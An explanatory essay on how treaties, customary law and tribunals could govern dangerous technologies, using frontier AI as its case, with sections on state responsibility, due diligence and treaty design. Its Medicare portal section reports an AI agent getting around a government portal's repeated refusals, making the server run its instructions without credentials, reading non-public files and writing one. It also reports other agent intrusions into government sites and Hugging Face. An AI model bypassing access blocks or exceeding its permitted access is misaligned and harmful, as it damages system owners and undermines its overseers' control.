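# International law, treaties and tribunals for governing dangerous technologies, with advanced AI as the test case

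## How international law binds states, and why technology risks need it

International law is the body of rules that states treat as binding in their dealings with one another. Most of it concerns ordinary business such as air traffic, trade and the post. Over the past century, though, governments have also used it to control technologies that can do serious harm across borders, such as nuclear material, chemical and biological weapons, and the industrial gases that thin the ozone layer. They have used written agreements, inspection agencies and occasionally courts. Whether the same instruments could control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how international law comes to bind states.

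No world legislature exists. A national parliament can pass a law against the wishes of the people who must obey it, and police and courts can enforce it, but nobody holds that power over states. The General Assembly of the United Nations (UN), in which every member state has one vote, can recommend actions to states but generally cannot order them. The UN Security Council can issue binding decisions where it finds a threat to peace, which is the nearest thing to international legislation. But states accepted this power when they joined the UN Charter, and any of the Council's five permanent members, among them the United States and China, can veto a decision. Otherwise, a state is bound by the rules it has agreed to and by some unwritten rules that have grown out of the general practice of states.

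### Treaties, custom and political commitments

The agreements are treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making and applying them. Its definition covers any written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". A convention, protocol or pact can therefore be a treaty, and a document headed "agreement" may not be one, depending on whether the states meant to create legal obligations. International organisations can also make treaties, under similar rules. The Centre for International Law's text of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) refers in its preamble to the "consensual nature of treaties", and nearly everything else in this field depends on that principle of consent.

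A state usually signs a treaty first and ratifies it later. Ratification formally tells the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding, although some treaties bind on signature alone if their text says so. The state becomes a party once it has consented and the treaty has entered into force for it, and from then on it must perform the treaty in good faith. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. A government that stays out of an AI treaty therefore has no obligations under it, even if its absence defeats the treaty's purpose.

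Customary international law is unwritten. *Identification of customary international law* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, requires both a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). Governments routinely receive visiting presidents with a guard of honour, but they don't think the law obliges them to, so the practice has not become customary law. The immunity of foreign ambassadors from arrest did become customary law, because states respected it and treated violations as unlawful. Custom binds even states that never signed anything. Consent matters only in a weaker form: a state that opposed a customary rule while it was forming, and has kept opposing it, is not bound by it. The Commission calls such a state a "persistent objector".

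Custom is poorly suited to making new rules about AI, because it requires general practice among states, and few states have any practice in governing the most capable models, which change within months. It is more useful for applying old, general rules to new technology, since these already apply without negotiation. One such rule is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can also become customary, and it then binds states that never joined the treaty.

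States also make promises that they do not intend as law, which lawyers call political commitments or soft law. One example is the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly annexed to a resolution in 2024. Its aims include identifying and mitigating risks and ensuring human oversight of technology, as noted in the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the Assembly set up. A government that ignored those aims would break a political promise but no legal duty. The line between soft and hard law is less sharp in practice than on paper. The Commission's conclusions on custom are not a treaty, and the General Assembly merely "took note" of them. Yet lawyers arguing about custom will usually start from them because, according to the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, they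 reflect the approach that states and international courts already take.

No police force enforces treaties, but making a commitment legally binding changes mainly what other states may do about a breach and what excuses the state in breach may offer. The other parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and an injured state may in some circumstances take countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make it comply. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars the state in breach from using its own constitution, parliament or courts as an excuse. A treaty also binds later governments, which can leave it only as the treaty or the general law of treaties allows, whereas a new minister can drop a non-binding declaration with a press release. In many countries ratification requires a vote in the legislature, which gives other governments some evidence of how strong domestic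 support is. However, a declaration can be ready after one summit and may attract states that would never sign a treaty with the same wording. How far legal form changes what states actually do is an empirical question on which scholars disagree.

### How the rules reach companies

Treaties on dangerous technology bind states, so a company that trains an AI model is not a party to any of them and cannot breach one. International criminal law does bind individuals directly, but only for a short list of crimes such as genocide, so it is little help in governing software releases. The gap mattered less for nuclear weapons, because governments built them, but it matters a great deal for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and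 release.

Suppose a state ratifies a treaty that requires a safety test before anyone trains a model above a certain size. Companies in that state have no duty to test until its legislature turns the promise into a rule for them, chooses an agency, and gives that agency power to inspect and fine. Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly, but a provision that needs an inspector and a penalty would require legislation almost anywhere. If the legislature does not act, the state is in breach towards the other parties and has no excuse, while companies can still train models without the test under domestic law.

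A second gap is geographic, because a firm can move its work to a country outside the treaty without moving its staff. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) points out that the location of an AI supercomputer does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many owners rent out capacity remotely. A developer in one country can train a model on machines in another and sell it in many others. The treaty's drafters must decide whether the duty to regulate falls on the developer's state, the state where the machines are located, the states where the customers live, or several of these.

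### Accidents, misuse and races

A state can regulate firms on its own territory without a treaty. It needs help from other states when the harm may start abroad, and the help it needs depends on how the harm arises.

Some harms are accidents that spread across borders. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation two days later. Neighbouring countries wanted early warning, but the Soviet government had reasons of pride and secrecy to keep quiet. An agreement on such accidents has to oblige states to notify and assist one another, and within five months of the explosion governments had adopted a convention on each duty. In a comparable AI accident, agents (systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal) might damage computer networks abroad against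 their operators' instructions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that in some cases they already do not.

Misuse by private actors is a different problem, because someone intends the harm but no government need be involved. In 1995 members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Most states want to prevent such acts, but their laws differ, and criminals can operate where the law is weakest. An agreement against misuse therefore has to make every party forbid the same acts and control the same materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each party to apply the treaty's prohibitions to everyone on its territory through its own criminal law. With AI the gap between national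 laws may be harder to close. The UN panel warns that advanced systems may let novices do harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also judges that a developer has almost no ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because others can retrain it for malicious purposes. A model released lawfully in one country is thus available to criminals in every country, and the first country cannot undo the release by changing its law later.

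In a race between states, the danger comes from governments themselves, and each may be acting out of fear. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals that neither would have wanted on its own, because each expected the other to pull ahead. An agreement has to restrain both sides and reassure each that the other is holding back. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting their missile defences. The limits would have been worth little without monitoring, so the treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to watch it.

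How much reassurance can achieve depends on what each side wants. Suppose two states must each choose between restraint and pressing on. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, and both dread being the only one to hold back. If each would willingly hold back as long as the other did, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. The obstacle is mistrust, and good inspection may be nearly enough to overcome it. If each would do better still by pressing on while the other held back, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and information alone will not help. The agreement must also make cheating unprofitable, either by detecting it before the cheater benefits or by penalizing it. Which game describes advanced AI depends as much on what officials believe as on the facts. Officials who think a lead brings lasting dominance will see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think the winner may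 lose control of its own systems have a reason to stop even if they could cheat.

The same technology can pose all these dangers at once, and a remedy for one can make another worse. A full account of an accident helps neighbouring states protect themselves, but a rival may also learn something about the system from it, or a criminal may learn how to repeat the damage. A race can also make accidents more likely if developers cut their testing short to keep up.

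### Frontier AI and the computing power behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can perform, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks. Developers train them on AI chips, processors that have very fast memory and units dedicated to multiplying large tables of numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Pilz and colleagues credit Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed it would pass 10²³ FLOP in a little over eight minutes,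 though real training runs reach only part of the peak. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so any fixed compute figure in a treaty will quickly become outdated.

Compute interests treaty designers because chips, unlike ideas or code, are physical, expensive and hard to make. According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a single firm holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and Nvidia in the United States for chip design. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, with the research group Epoch AI estimating that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. By country, the UN panel puts about 75% of the computing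 power of the top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States, about 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. These country shares come from the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, which runs to March 2025 and captures only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity. The researchers believe the overall distribution is broadly representative, but warn that country shares may change dramatically. Even rough shares matter because international law depends on states' consent. The United States and China could together bring most of the known machines under a common rule, but if either refused, other countries' participation could not make up for its absence.

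### The tasks in order

Anyone designing such an agreement or judging a draft would do well to start with what existing law requires, because custom and older treaties apply to AI even without a new agreement. The next steps are to choose the kind of agreement and the place to negotiate it, and then to make the agreed text binding. The drafters must define what they forbid or require in terms that will still fit AI models a few years later, and they must give states reasons to join, stay in and update the rules. They also need a way to check compliance. Decades of experience with nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, both good and bad, can inform how they do this for chips and models. They then need to decide how to settle disputes, including whether an international court has a role, and how to respond to a breach. After working through these parts, they can ask whether states, above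 all the United States and China, will agree to any of it, and how much treaties and tribunals could achieve if they did.

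## Finding out what existing law already requires

A government harmed by a foreign AI system can complain without waiting for an AI treaty, because older rules may already have obliged the other state to act differently. Lawyers look for a breach of those rules in a settled order. They establish whose conduct caused the harm, which duty that state owed, whether it broke the duty, and what it must do to make amends. This order comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. Like the Commission's conclusions on custom, the Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments routinely rely on them, and a claim framed any other way would look odd. The Articles set out almost none of the duties themselves, which come from treaties and custom. For harm that crosses borders, the main source is a line of cases about fumes, mines, a paper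 mill and, most recently, the climate.

### Whose conduct it was

Attribution is the legal test for treating a person's or company's conduct as the conduct of a state. Under Article 4, the acts of any state organ, such as a ministry, an army unit or a town council, count as the state's own. Article 5 extends this to private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison, but only while they are exercising it. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Most of what companies do falls under none of these articles.

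The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, has read the control test narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that the United States had acted unlawfully by financing, training and arming the contra rebels. But it did not attribute the contras' own abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses took place. A state can also become responsible for private acts by adopting them, as Iran did after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The Court held Iran responsible at first only for failing to protect the embassy, but treated the occupation itself as Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and ordered it to continue.

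A defence ministry's contract with an AI company would therefore not turn the company's experiments into acts of the state. If an intelligence agency ran the same model itself, Article 4 would apply, and under Article 7 a state is responsible for its organs' conduct even when they exceed their instructions. The Commission had human officials in mind, and no international court has yet ruled on software that ignored its orders. The sensible reading is that the software is the agency's tool and the state is responsible for its use. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem considers a harder case, in which a state's defensive AI system launches an operation against another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Whether their ignorance matters depends on the duty in question, because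 the Articles contain no general requirement of intent.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

A state may be responsible for failing to restrain a company, even when the company acts on its own. The idea goes back to a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitrate, and the tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes injury by fumes in another, provided the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal had awarded US$78,000 in 1938, on top of US$350,000 that Canada had already agreed to pay, and in 1941 it ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. Because it did not ask how careful Canada had been, lawyers have read *Trail Smelter* both as a rule of strict liability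 and as an early form of due diligence.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held that a state must not "allow knowingly" the use of its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than forty people. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but Albania's duty did not depend on who the minelayers were, or whether they were private or public. The Court found that Albania, which kept a close watch on the channel, must have known of the minefield and should have warned shipping. Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove knowledge, but it also kept Britain from collecting direct evidence, so the Court was willing to infer knowledge from circumstances. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

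*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) concerned a Finnish-owned mill that Uruguay had licensed on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ explained what diligence involves when the risk comes from business. A state needs suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", for public and private operators alike. Before it permits an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border, it must have the effects assessed. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before licensing the mill, but Argentina could not prove that the mill had polluted the river or that Uruguay had been careless about the discharges. The Court awarded no money. The case matters for AI because it shows that a state can lose on procedure even where nobody can prove harm.

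Two courts have since applied the duty to the climate in advisory opinions, which carry authority but do not bind states as judgments do. In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so states must take all necessary measures against them. The Tribunal described this as a duty of conduct, so a state that takes those measures does not breach the duty merely because harm follows. But the standard of care is "stringent" because the possible harm is serious and irreversible, and it can be even stricter for pollution that crosses borders. For private emitters, states must maintain laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must make sure they work.

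The ICJ's opinion of July 2025 went further in one respect that matters for AI, holding that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system exists in customary law as well as in the climate treaties, and so binds states that haven't joined them. The care required increases with the risk and with scientific knowledge, and varies with a state's means. Where serious harm threatens, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. The judges also addressed the objection that companies, not governments, burn most of the fuel. They did not attribute the companies' emissions to the state, but a state that fails to regulate those emissions is responsible for that failure, since an omission by a legislature or regulator is clearly the state's conduct under Article 4.

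Both opinions concern the environment, a field in which states have accepted duties of prevention for decades, so their conclusions about emissions do not automatically apply to AI models. The International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing transboundary harm, also of 2001, cover only activities that threaten harm through their "physical consequences". An AI system that helped to release a pathogen or shut down a power station abroad might fit that description, but one that copied files probably would not. *Corfu Channel* is the better precedent for cases like file copying, because the Court referred there to the rights of other states in general.

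### Liability without fault

Due diligence is a duty based on fault, so a state that took reasonable care owes nothing, however bad the damage. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, however, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects cause on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, and the victim has to prove only the damage and where the object came from. The Convention still requires fault for collisions in space, where both sides chose to take the risk. A launching state includes any state from whose territory the launch takes place, so these rules also apply to a government when a private company's rocket causes the damage.

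On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up and scattered radioactive debris over a vast area of northern Canada. Canadian and American teams searched for months. The operation cost Canada about C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the cost, in a settlement that did not mention liability. Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, because liability under the Liability Convention is strict. However, the Convention defines damage as loss of life, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property, and it was open to dispute whether the cost of finding debris in empty country counted. The settlement left that question open, and a breach of a computer network would raise a similar dispute about what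 counts as damage.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave his government's account of such a breach on 24 September 2026, in *Press conference* (2026). On 18 June, a research team at the American company OpenAI was using an internal model as an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent turned to a portal where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks. It read public and non-public files and, according to Services Australia, also wrote files to the internal server. Albanese said there was no evidence so far that it had accessed personal information.

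Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the intrusion from almost 100 pages of correspondence that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The intrusion took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the model had deleted data or kept a way back in. Services Australia rated the impact as low.

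OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not send the email until 10 September, and sent it to a public tip-off address. Services Australia's staff opened it almost 36 hours later, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* recounts. He also confirmed that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Kwon called the breaches accidental, and the company said they happened while it was evaluating the model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

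On these facts, Australia could not hold the United States responsible by attributing OpenAI's conduct to it. OpenAI is not an organ of the US government, and no law empowers it to exercise public authority when it tests a model. According to the Australian account, the company's own researchers ran the agent and no US agency gave instructions. Even if a US agency had funded the research, *Nicaragua* would require control over the operation itself, and even the researchers did not intend the break-in. The US government has not adopted the act as its own either. Australia would therefore have to complain of something the US government itself did or failed to do.

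### Whether due diligence applies in cyberspace

The obvious candidate is a failure of due diligence, but states disagree about whether that duty exists online. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it does, as did the African Union in a 2024 common position. They argue that *Corfu Channel* set out a general consequence of sovereignty: a state that claims exclusive authority over its territory must take some care about what leaves it. On this view, the duty applies whatever the technology, so nobody needs to prove a separate rule for computers.

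New Zealand, Israel and the United Kingdom have taken the opposite view, that a specific duty for cyberspace has not become custom. They point out that governments discussed the matter at the UN and chose to write a voluntary norm, and they argue that states would hardly have needed one if they had thought the law already required it. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed only that states "should not knowingly allow" their territory to be used for wrongful acts through computer networks. Some governments also fear that a binding duty would oblige them to monitor all traffic through their networks. The United States has promoted these norms as voluntary, so Australia would struggle to show that it accepts anything stronger. Australia's own cyber strategy of 2017 said only that a state aware of a wrongful act from its territory, and able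 to stop it, "should" take reasonable steps.

The reasoning from *Corfu Channel* seems the better of the two, because the Court did not confine its principle to the sea and a voluntary norm does not abolish an older duty. But the duty it supports is narrow. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of experts' view of how international law applies to cyber operations, does not require general monitoring in advance. It accepts a duty of due diligence online only where a state knows or should know of an operation with serious adverse consequences for another state. The Medicare intrusion falls well short of that threshold. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called its impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports him saying that the information had since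 become public anyway.

### Access without damage

Australia might reply that the entry itself was the injury, whatever the agent took. This would be a claim about sovereignty, for which van Benthem notes that the *Tallinn Manual* gives two grounds: infringement of a state's territorial integrity, and interference with inherently governmental functions. The Manual's experts agreed that a remote operation by a state breaches territorial integrity if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, but they could not agree on whether milder effects do. The agent left a test file and broke nothing. Services Australia closed the portal, but only as a precaution and nearly three months later. Interference with governmental functions is no easier to show, since the agent did not stop Medicare from paying claims or disrupt any other work of government.

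States are again divided, this time over whether a cyber intrusion that does no damage can breach sovereignty. France holds that another state's unauthorised penetration of its systems may do so, and the African Union expressly rejects any minimum threshold of harm. Germany would disregard negligible effects. The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and recognises only narrower prohibitions such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. *Corfu Channel* gives some support to the French and African Union view. After the explosions, the British navy swept the Albanian channel for mines without permission, and the Court found that this violated Albania's sovereignty even though it did no damage. But that case concerned warships in territorial waters. Governments constantly spy on one another's networks and rarely call it unlawful in itself,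 so it is hard to find the general practice and legal conviction needed to make the French or African Union view customary law.

Winning this point would do little for Australia by itself, because the duty to respect sovereignty binds states, not companies like OpenAI. The finding would matter if a US agency had operated the agent, or if Australia used it to help show that the United States had allowed its territory to be used against Australia's rights. Albanese's government also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence under Australian criminal law, but the answer would not settle the international question.

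### Proving foreseeability and causation

If a similar agent did serious damage and a tribunal accepted a duty of diligence online, the injured state would have to show that the US government knew or ought to have known of the risk. That would be difficult for 18 June 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July, and Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed its own models' intrusions only at the end of that month. OpenAI says it learnt of the Medicare breach in August. Its silence until September could count against the United States under the duty to warn in *Corfu Channel* only if US officials also knew.

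Each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, makes this point about American negligence law in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, saying that proof "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The same point applies to governments. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did unintended things. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had also reported another hack to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. After that, the US government could hardly claim surprise if an American AI agent did the same thing again with worse results.

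The US response would then come under scrutiny. *Pulp Mills* calls for suitable rules and vigilance in enforcing them. The main US hacking statute requires intent, and The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that no court has decided whose intent counts when a program breaks in by itself. As of late September, the FBI had announced no investigation into the autonomous attacks. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). That would leave accidents largely to private lawsuits. A claimant could fairly call this a gap in regulation. The United States could answer that a few months is not long to legislate for a new hazard, and that the duty of diligence lets a government choose its means.

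Even after proving a breach, a claimant would have to prove causation to receive compensation. The ICJ's climate opinion requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. In climate cases, the difficulty is dividing one harm among thousands of emitters. An AI intrusion may be easier to trace, since logs can link it to one developer, but the claimant must also connect the damage to the government's failure to act, for example by showing that a reasonable testing law would have stopped the AI agent involved. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica but refused compensation, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian action would have averted the killings. If a court applied the same standard to AI claims, few claimants would receive compensation.

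Another problem is that a private company holds the evidence. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion for almost three months, and OpenAI's review of its own past activity covered about 50 petabytes of data on the company's machines. Judges could draw inferences, as they did against Albania, but Albania had watched the channel itself, whereas the government here may never have seen the company's records.

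If Australia established a breach, the Articles would require the United States to end it and, where circumstances required, give assurances against repetition. The United States would also owe full reparation for the injury through restitution where possible, compensation for financial loss, and satisfaction, such as a formal apology, for whatever money could not repair. Australia might claim the cost of its forensic investigation, for which *Cosmos 954* is a helpful but inconclusive precedent. The United States would point to the flaw in the portal, because Article 39 lets a court take account of the victim's own negligence. OpenAI's apology to the hearing would not discharge any duty the US government owed. Whether any court could hear the claim, and what Australia could lawfully do if the United States refused to pay, are separate questions.

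Existing law is therefore most useful to a government before any damage has occurred. The government can tell another state, with good legal support, that it must regulate a known risk of serious physical harm abroad even if the AI company is privately owned, and that it must take more care as the evidence grows. It can also ask to see the state's rules and how they are enforced. But customary law doesn't specify which models to test or how soon to report an intrusion, and it provides no inspector to check. A treaty could settle these points. It could also borrow from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for private activities in space as well as their own and requires them to authorise and continually supervise companies. With a similar clause for AI, Australia would not have to prove that Washington had directed OpenAI's test.

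## Choosing the kind of agreement and the place to negotiate it

A duty to supervise AI companies could go into a treaty, a joint declaration or a UN Security Council resolution, and each would bind a different set of states. Its sponsors must decide whether the text will be legally binding, whether to write all the rules at once or leave some for later, how many states to invite, and whether any one state can block the rest. Each decision limits the others. For example, a government that wants every military power to take part will probably have to offer each a veto, and will then get only what the most reluctant will accept.

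### Obligation, precision and delegation

Binding agreements can constrain states to very different degrees. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three scales for comparing them. Obligation is the degree to which states accept a rule as law, from expressly denying any legal intent, through promising to "endeavor" to do something, to accepting an unconditional duty. Precision is how little room the wording leaves for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. Delegation is how much authority states give to a court, agency or other third party to interpret the rules, apply them or add to them.

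| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on intellectual property of the World Trade Organization (TRIPS, 1994) | High | High | High |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963), against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | High | High | Almost none |
| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975), on security and cooperation in Europe | None | Moderate | Low |

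An agreement's score can change even if its text doesn't. The World Trade Organization's appellate tribunal stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so TRIPS would score lower on delegation today. The scales also don't measure how strict a rule is. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is precise, but it won't slow down someone who normally drives at 50, whereas "drive slowly" might. A treaty limit on training compute could likewise be precise but too high to restrain anyone.

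The test ban could work with almost no delegation to an outside body because states could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere with their own instruments. AI training is harder to detect. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which model its chips are training, so an AI treaty probably needs a stronger outside body.

An AI agreement may also need an independent body to interpret its rules. Where lawmakers cannot foresee every case, they can write a broad standard and let a court work out the details, as the US Congress did when it banned conspiracies "in restraint of trade". But most international rules have no such court, and Abbott and colleagues point out that the states whose conduct a vague rule should govern then usually interpret it themselves. The speed of change in AI is a good argument for broad wording, but without an independent body each government would judge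 its own companies. Governments that distrust such bodies tend to ask for precision instead. In the 1998 negotiations on the International Criminal Court, for example, the United States asked for an exact definition of every offence.

### A declaration on military AI

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, set out the advantages of binding, precise rules that a third party applies, but stressed that governments often prefer softer agreements. These are quick to reach and easy to drop, and they leave governments with more control.

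On 5 February 2026, a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, produced a text of this kind. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Signatories would also share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". Although the document is not legally binding, only 35 of the 85 states present signed it, and the United States and China did not (Reuters, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, The Straits Times).

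States could join later without ratification, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) eventually listed 45 of them. At least 60 had endorsed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States had endorsed the Seoul document. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that the new document's more concrete policies made some governments uncomfortable, even though it had no legal force. Delegates also mentioned the strained relations between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", since governments fear accepting limits that their adversaries don't. A non-binding text does little to allay that fear, because keeping a voluntary promise limits a state as much as keeping a legal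 one.

### One treaty or a framework with protocols

A framework convention contains general aims, some institutions and a procedure for adding protocols, which are separate treaties with detailed rules. States can join the framework first and decide about each protocol later. The 1985 ozone convention was mostly general language, but governments added precise limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, this design would let states start exchanging information about incidents before they agree on what to restrict. It would also let them replace an outdated protocol without renegotiating the rest. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty is titled a framework convention.

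Governments may take credit for the framework and never write the protocols. A single detailed treaty avoids this because a state must accept the prohibitions and the inspections together. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, but diplomats in Geneva spent more than a decade negotiating it. Most rules about particular AI models would be outdated after a negotiation that long.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is also a framework. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, and a state can join by accepting any two of them. In 1995 the parties added a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. So a framework can produce a preventive ban that the major powers join, at least if they can easily do without the weapon.

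### How many states, and who can stop them

A small group of states can reach an agreement quickly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963, after years of wider talks had stalled, and then opened it to all states. But France and China, which had no part in the negotiations, refused to join, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States and China could likewise draft an AI agreement together, but states that had no say in it might feel little duty to help with tasks such as turning away developers who want to escape the rules.

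In larger conferences the decision rule matters most. Under consensus, a text passes only if no state objects. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote unless it chooses another rule. States that lose the vote do not have to join the treaty, but a government still has reasons to oppose a text it would not join. The treaty can stigmatize a weapon, discourage allies and manufacturers from dealing in it, and help a customary rule to form.

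### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW now has 128 parties, and they decide by consensus. In 2014 they began discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three informal meetings of experts and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. By the review conference of December 2021, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking those negotiations. The United States suggested two years of work on a code of conduct, which few states supported. The parties settled for ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures.

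Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 2023, one of its committees approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty. That month, according to a United Nations (2025) document, the CCW parties told their expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature. This allowed governments that opposed a treaty to help draft the instrument's contents.

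The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised over 30 days of formal meetings. In 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Austria and Belgium preferred the stronger word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia objected that the term was subjective, and the United States that it was new and not a requirement of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

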